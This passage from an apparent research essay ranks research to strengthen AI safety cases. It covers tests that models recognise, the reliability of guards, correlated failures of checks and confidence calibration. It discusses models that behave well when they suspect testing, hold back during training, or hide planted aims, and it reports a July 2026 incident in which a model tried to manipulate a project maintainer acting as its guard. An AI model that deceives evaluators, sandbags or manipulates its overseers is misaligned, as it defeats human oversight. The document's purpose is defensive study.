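Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this style of safety case starts too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only because it passed its tests. Most sketches for advanced AI concentrate on whether to deploy a finished model, so they may miss questions about earlier choices, such as whether to remove knowledge of weapons from the training data, or whether to build a more capable model whose reasoning people cannot read. The debate sketch is partly an exception, because its main evidence would come from the training method. But the criticism is a good reason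 not to assume that a list of gaps taken from sketches is complete.

### Tests that work on models that recognise tests

Test A is no longer worth running if more than about a quarter of the unsafe systems it would otherwise catch recognise the test and behave well. Its detection rate then falls below 59.5%, and passing it no longer justifies release. Some recent models suspect they are being tested in most cases, so this problem affects almost every claim about how a language model will behave.

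UK AISI proposes several ways to study and detect models that hold back during training. Researchers could deliberately train models to hold back and see which countermeasures work. They could sample many answers from a trusted model, take the best, and use its score to estimate how well the suspect model should do. In a debate, they could freeze one model and keep training its opponent. If the frozen model had left weaknesses in its play, the stronger opponent should find them, and the frozen model's reward should fall. If the reward stays about the same, that is evidence that the frozen model was not holding back.

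By 2026, researchers had restored hidden abilities in a few deliberately altered models, changed models' beliefs about their graders, and replayed a real incident. These results are promising, but they come from small numbers of models. A safety case needs a detection rate from a blind trial, in which a red team hides misbehaviour using methods it chooses, and testers who don't know those methods try to expose it. UK AISI's agenda suggests a similar trial of whether training methods remove planted goals.

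Research on detecting hidden aims in models is expensive, because researchers need access to the weights of advanced models and may have to repeat the work for each generation. It might also fail, because a method that works on models a red team altered to hide their aims may not work on models that developed this behavior on their own. Even so, a reliable method could turn many test results that are now almost useless into evidence that changes decisions.

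### Whether different methods miss the same faults

Suppose a developer has two different tests, each as good as Test B and worth nothing alone. If their errors are independent, only 25% of unsafe systems pass both, and the pair is worth 1.91. If the tests always miss the same systems, the pair is also worth nothing.

A developer who considers these two possibilities equally likely would release the system after two clear results, with an expected value of 0.68. A developer who knew beforehand which possibility was true would expect 0.96. Knowing which is true is therefore worth about 0.27 for one decision. If 100 developers face similar decisions and can all use the answer, it is worth 27 in total, six times the maximum value of any research on a single decision.

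Many proposals depend on whether safeguards or arguments fail independently. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend several layers of protection but argue that nobody can validate a claim that the layers fail independently. At very low failure rates, the zero-failure bound supports their argument. If two components each fail once in 10,000 uses, independence would make them fail together once in 100 million, and a developer would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure to show that rate.

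Measuring how often two checks fail together is much easier when failures are common. Researchers would usually need only about two dozen models with planted behaviours to tell whether two audit methods miss the same 25% of behaviours or the same 50%. The AuditBench collection already has 56 models. Researchers could run every method on all of them and publish which behaviours each method missed, as well as the averages. They could also run pedestrian detectors and the sensors that check them on the same recorded scenes, and publish which failures each one had.

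This research is cheap and likely to produce a usable answer. The main doubt is whether methods that miss different planted faults would also miss different natural ones. Researchers can reduce this doubt by including faults that developers found by accident in real systems, although there will be fewer of these than planted faults.

### Does a better measurement mean less harm?

Burton and Herd end *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* with three proposals for research. One is that researchers who invent a way to improve robustness, or to detect unfamiliar inputs, should state how they expect it to reduce harm and how someone could check. Otherwise, they may improve the measurement without strengthening the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that robustness is not the same as accurate perception.

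Researchers could test whether robustness predicts a detector's miss rate by running 20 detectors on recordings of the same million encounters with pedestrians. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 misses, enough for a fair estimate of its rate. If the true correlation between robustness and the miss rate were 0.6, the study would have about an 80% chance of finding it. The researchers could then simulate the car's braking after each miss to see which misses would lead to a collision. Nobody would be at risk, but the researchers would need another sensor to establish where the pedestrians were, and they would have to justify the simulation separately.

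A negative result would also be useful, because developers could stop collecting a kind of evidence that has little to do with harm. For language models, the nearest work is OpenAI's comparison of misbehaviour in simulated conversations with misbehaviour in real ones. It tests whether the rate measured in simulation holds in real use, but not whether the misbehaviour it counts leads to serious harm. That link is harder to study, because serious harms are rare and developers may never hear of them.

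### Measuring how hard a task is

Burton and Herd also want better measures of how complex a task and its environment are. Such measures could show at the start of a project whether a convincing safety case is possible, and whether an argument that worked for one task would work for another. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as points on a continuum, and considers whether this could show what level of safety is achievable.

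Learning theory is a starting point. Sample complexity, the number of examples a model needs to learn a task, depends on how flexible the model is. Burton and Herd note that this flexibility is hard to measure for a real network. They cite a substitute from 2018, intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of independent adjustments that lets a network learn the task well. But sample complexity and intrinsic dimension both describe how hard a task is to learn, and a task can be easy to learn on average while its rare cases remain hard to make safe.

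Researchers could check a measure of complexity against operational records. For example, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was much larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco, and a useful measure should predict a difference like this before the cars start driving. To calibrate the measure properly, researchers would need many finished safety cases with known outcomes, but few developers publish theirs as fully as the SMIRK team did.

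A measure would probably confirm Burton and Herd's view that pedestrian detection on open city streets and the tasks of general-purpose language models are too complex for a convincing safety argument with current methods. It would be more likely to change a decision in intermediate cases, such as a delivery robot on a hospital site.

### Checking confidence estimates and safety-case methods

Burton and Herd's remaining proposal is to combine methods for calculating confidence with their scales of uncertainty, and to build tools that update the result as new observations arrive. Herd has since worked on both parts, with methods for combining opinions across an argument and for updating them while a car drives, but updating a confidence estimate does not show that it is correct.

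Researchers can test whether assessors' confidence is justified by comparing their past confidence with outcomes. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in each of 27 separate claims. If that confidence is justified, four or more claims will turn out false only about 4% of the time. If claims of this kind are true only 80% of the time, four or more will turn out false about 82% of the time. A few dozen claims could expose serious overconfidence, provided that one mistake does not make many of them false.

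The claims should be testable within months, such as "night encounters will make up less than 9% of the total" or "an audit will find fewer than 1 label error in 1,000", because waiting for fatal accidents would take far too long. With such claims, the research takes little effort, since assessors only need to record their estimates before release and publish the results. The drawback is that assessors who are good at judging label errors may still be bad at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

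Controlled trials would test whether a method helps people find flaws. Suppose reviewers find a planted flaw half the time with ordinary review and 70% of the time when they search for defeaters. With one flaw per team, a trial would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each review took four person-months, as the review of DeepMind's case did, the trial would take 60 person-years. A trial using shorter cases with many planted flaws would take much less work, but the cases would be less realistic.

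A trial could also measure whether the people who decide on release understand the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers write down what they do and do not understand. They would then take tests of whether they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen in new conditions, challenge it, and revise it when evidence changes. The researchers applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that it changed the system's design as well as the argument. They have not tried the tests on anyone. A next step would be to give two groups of managers the same flawed safety case, prepare only one group with this method, and count how many in each group approve the release.

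### Guard the model or understand it?

Research priorities also depend on a disagreement about where assurance should come from. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem". Engineers can assure ordinary software because they know exactly how it works, but they lack that knowledge of a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the model as untrusted, check its outputs with separate components called guards, and arrange the system so that no single failure can cause an accident. They also want assurance to start from the particular use, because engineers can work out how reliable each part must be from the hazards of that use, but not from a general score for the model.

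This approach is most convincing when the guard is much simpler than the model. In a car, for example, a laser scanner and a short program could apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is within stopping distance. Engineers could verify the program, and the scanner works in the dark, so it would not share one of the camera's main weaknesses.

The developer still needs evidence that the guard is reliable. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the guard catches nine out of ten of those, which leaves 1 miss in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the guard catches at least nine out of ten takes only 29 pedestrians missed by the detector, if the guard catches them all. But the detector has to encounter about 29,000 pedestrians to miss 29, nearly as many as the 29,956 needed to test the whole system directly. The developer saves effort only by finding an easier way to collect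 misses, such as staging them on a track, or by having good reasons to think that the guard does not fail in the same situations as the detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may need machine learning too, since perceiving a road is hard without it. They acknowledge that correct behaviour is difficult to specify or check for general-purpose language models. They regard artificial general intelligence as remote, and would put effort into nearer threats from models only a little more powerful than those of 2025. That assumption looks weaker after the AISI incident of July 2026, in which the maintainer of the software project was in effect an external guard and the model tried to get past the maintainer by manipulation.

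The argument for understanding a model's internals is strongest when nobody can judge its outputs independently. If a model produces research that no human can check, another model of similar ability has to check it, and the developer then needs a reason to trust that second model. UK AISI expects that evidence against exploration hacking will probably require some understanding of what happens inside a model. Its researchers are unsure whether interpretability will provide enough, so they are also looking to singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. Results so far weaken the argument, because in the audits of planted behaviours, tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tool that used only text.

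In practice the two approaches overlap. The debate sketch relies on an offline data centre, regular resets and a separate checking process, all of which are guards. Bloomfield and Rushby call for research on checkers that may use AI but differ from the system they check and are "demonstrably more reliable", which would require evidence of that reliability.

The choice between funding research on guards and funding research on understanding the model depends largely on whether an output is simpler to check than to produce. Ordinary software can check a formal proof however the model found it, and a scanner can check whether something is in front of a car. In these cases, money spent on guards will probably remove more doubt than money spent on understanding the model. Persuasive advice, or a long research project with subtle errors, may have no simple check, which makes understanding the model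 much more important.

### A ranking

The ranking below assumes that severe harm from language models matters much more than a single road accident, that planted faults at least roughly resemble natural ones, that developers share what they learn, and that a bad result can stop a release. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has reliable figures for the costs or the chances of success.

| Rank | Research | Main reason for its place | What would change its place |
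|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests that work on models that recognise tests | Without them, good behaviour in a test may carry almost no weight | Evidence that results on planted faults do not carry over to natural ones |
| 2 | How often different methods miss the same fault | Cheap, and useful for both guards and combined evidence | Proof that dependence differs completely from one system to another |
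| 3 | Whether measured properties predict harm | Could show which evidence is worth collecting | Harms too rare to compare with any measurement |
| 4 | Checks of past confidence estimates | Cheap, and able to expose overconfidence within months | Success on small claims that does not extend to large ones |
| 5 | Controlled trials of safety-case methods | Could improve every review, but only if reviewers can stop a release | A cheap trial that finds a large effect |
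| 6 | Measures of task complexity | Most likely to confirm existing views of the hardest cases | A measure that predicts safety in a new city or task |

The top two research priorities rank closely. Research on models that recognise when they are being tested could remove the most uncertainty, but it is expensive and may not succeed. A funder with a small budget should start by finding out which methods miss the same faults, because much of the material already exists and the results would also show which tests to combine against a model that hides its behaviour.

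The cheaper studies are also more likely to finish before a release, while their results can still change the decision. Speed matters because, according to UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, that gap is growing fast.

For pedestrian detectors alone, the first item would drop out, because a detector does not change its behavior in response to being tested. The link between measured properties and harm would come first instead, because developers already have large recorded data sets on which to study it, and knowing what to measure would improve every later test.
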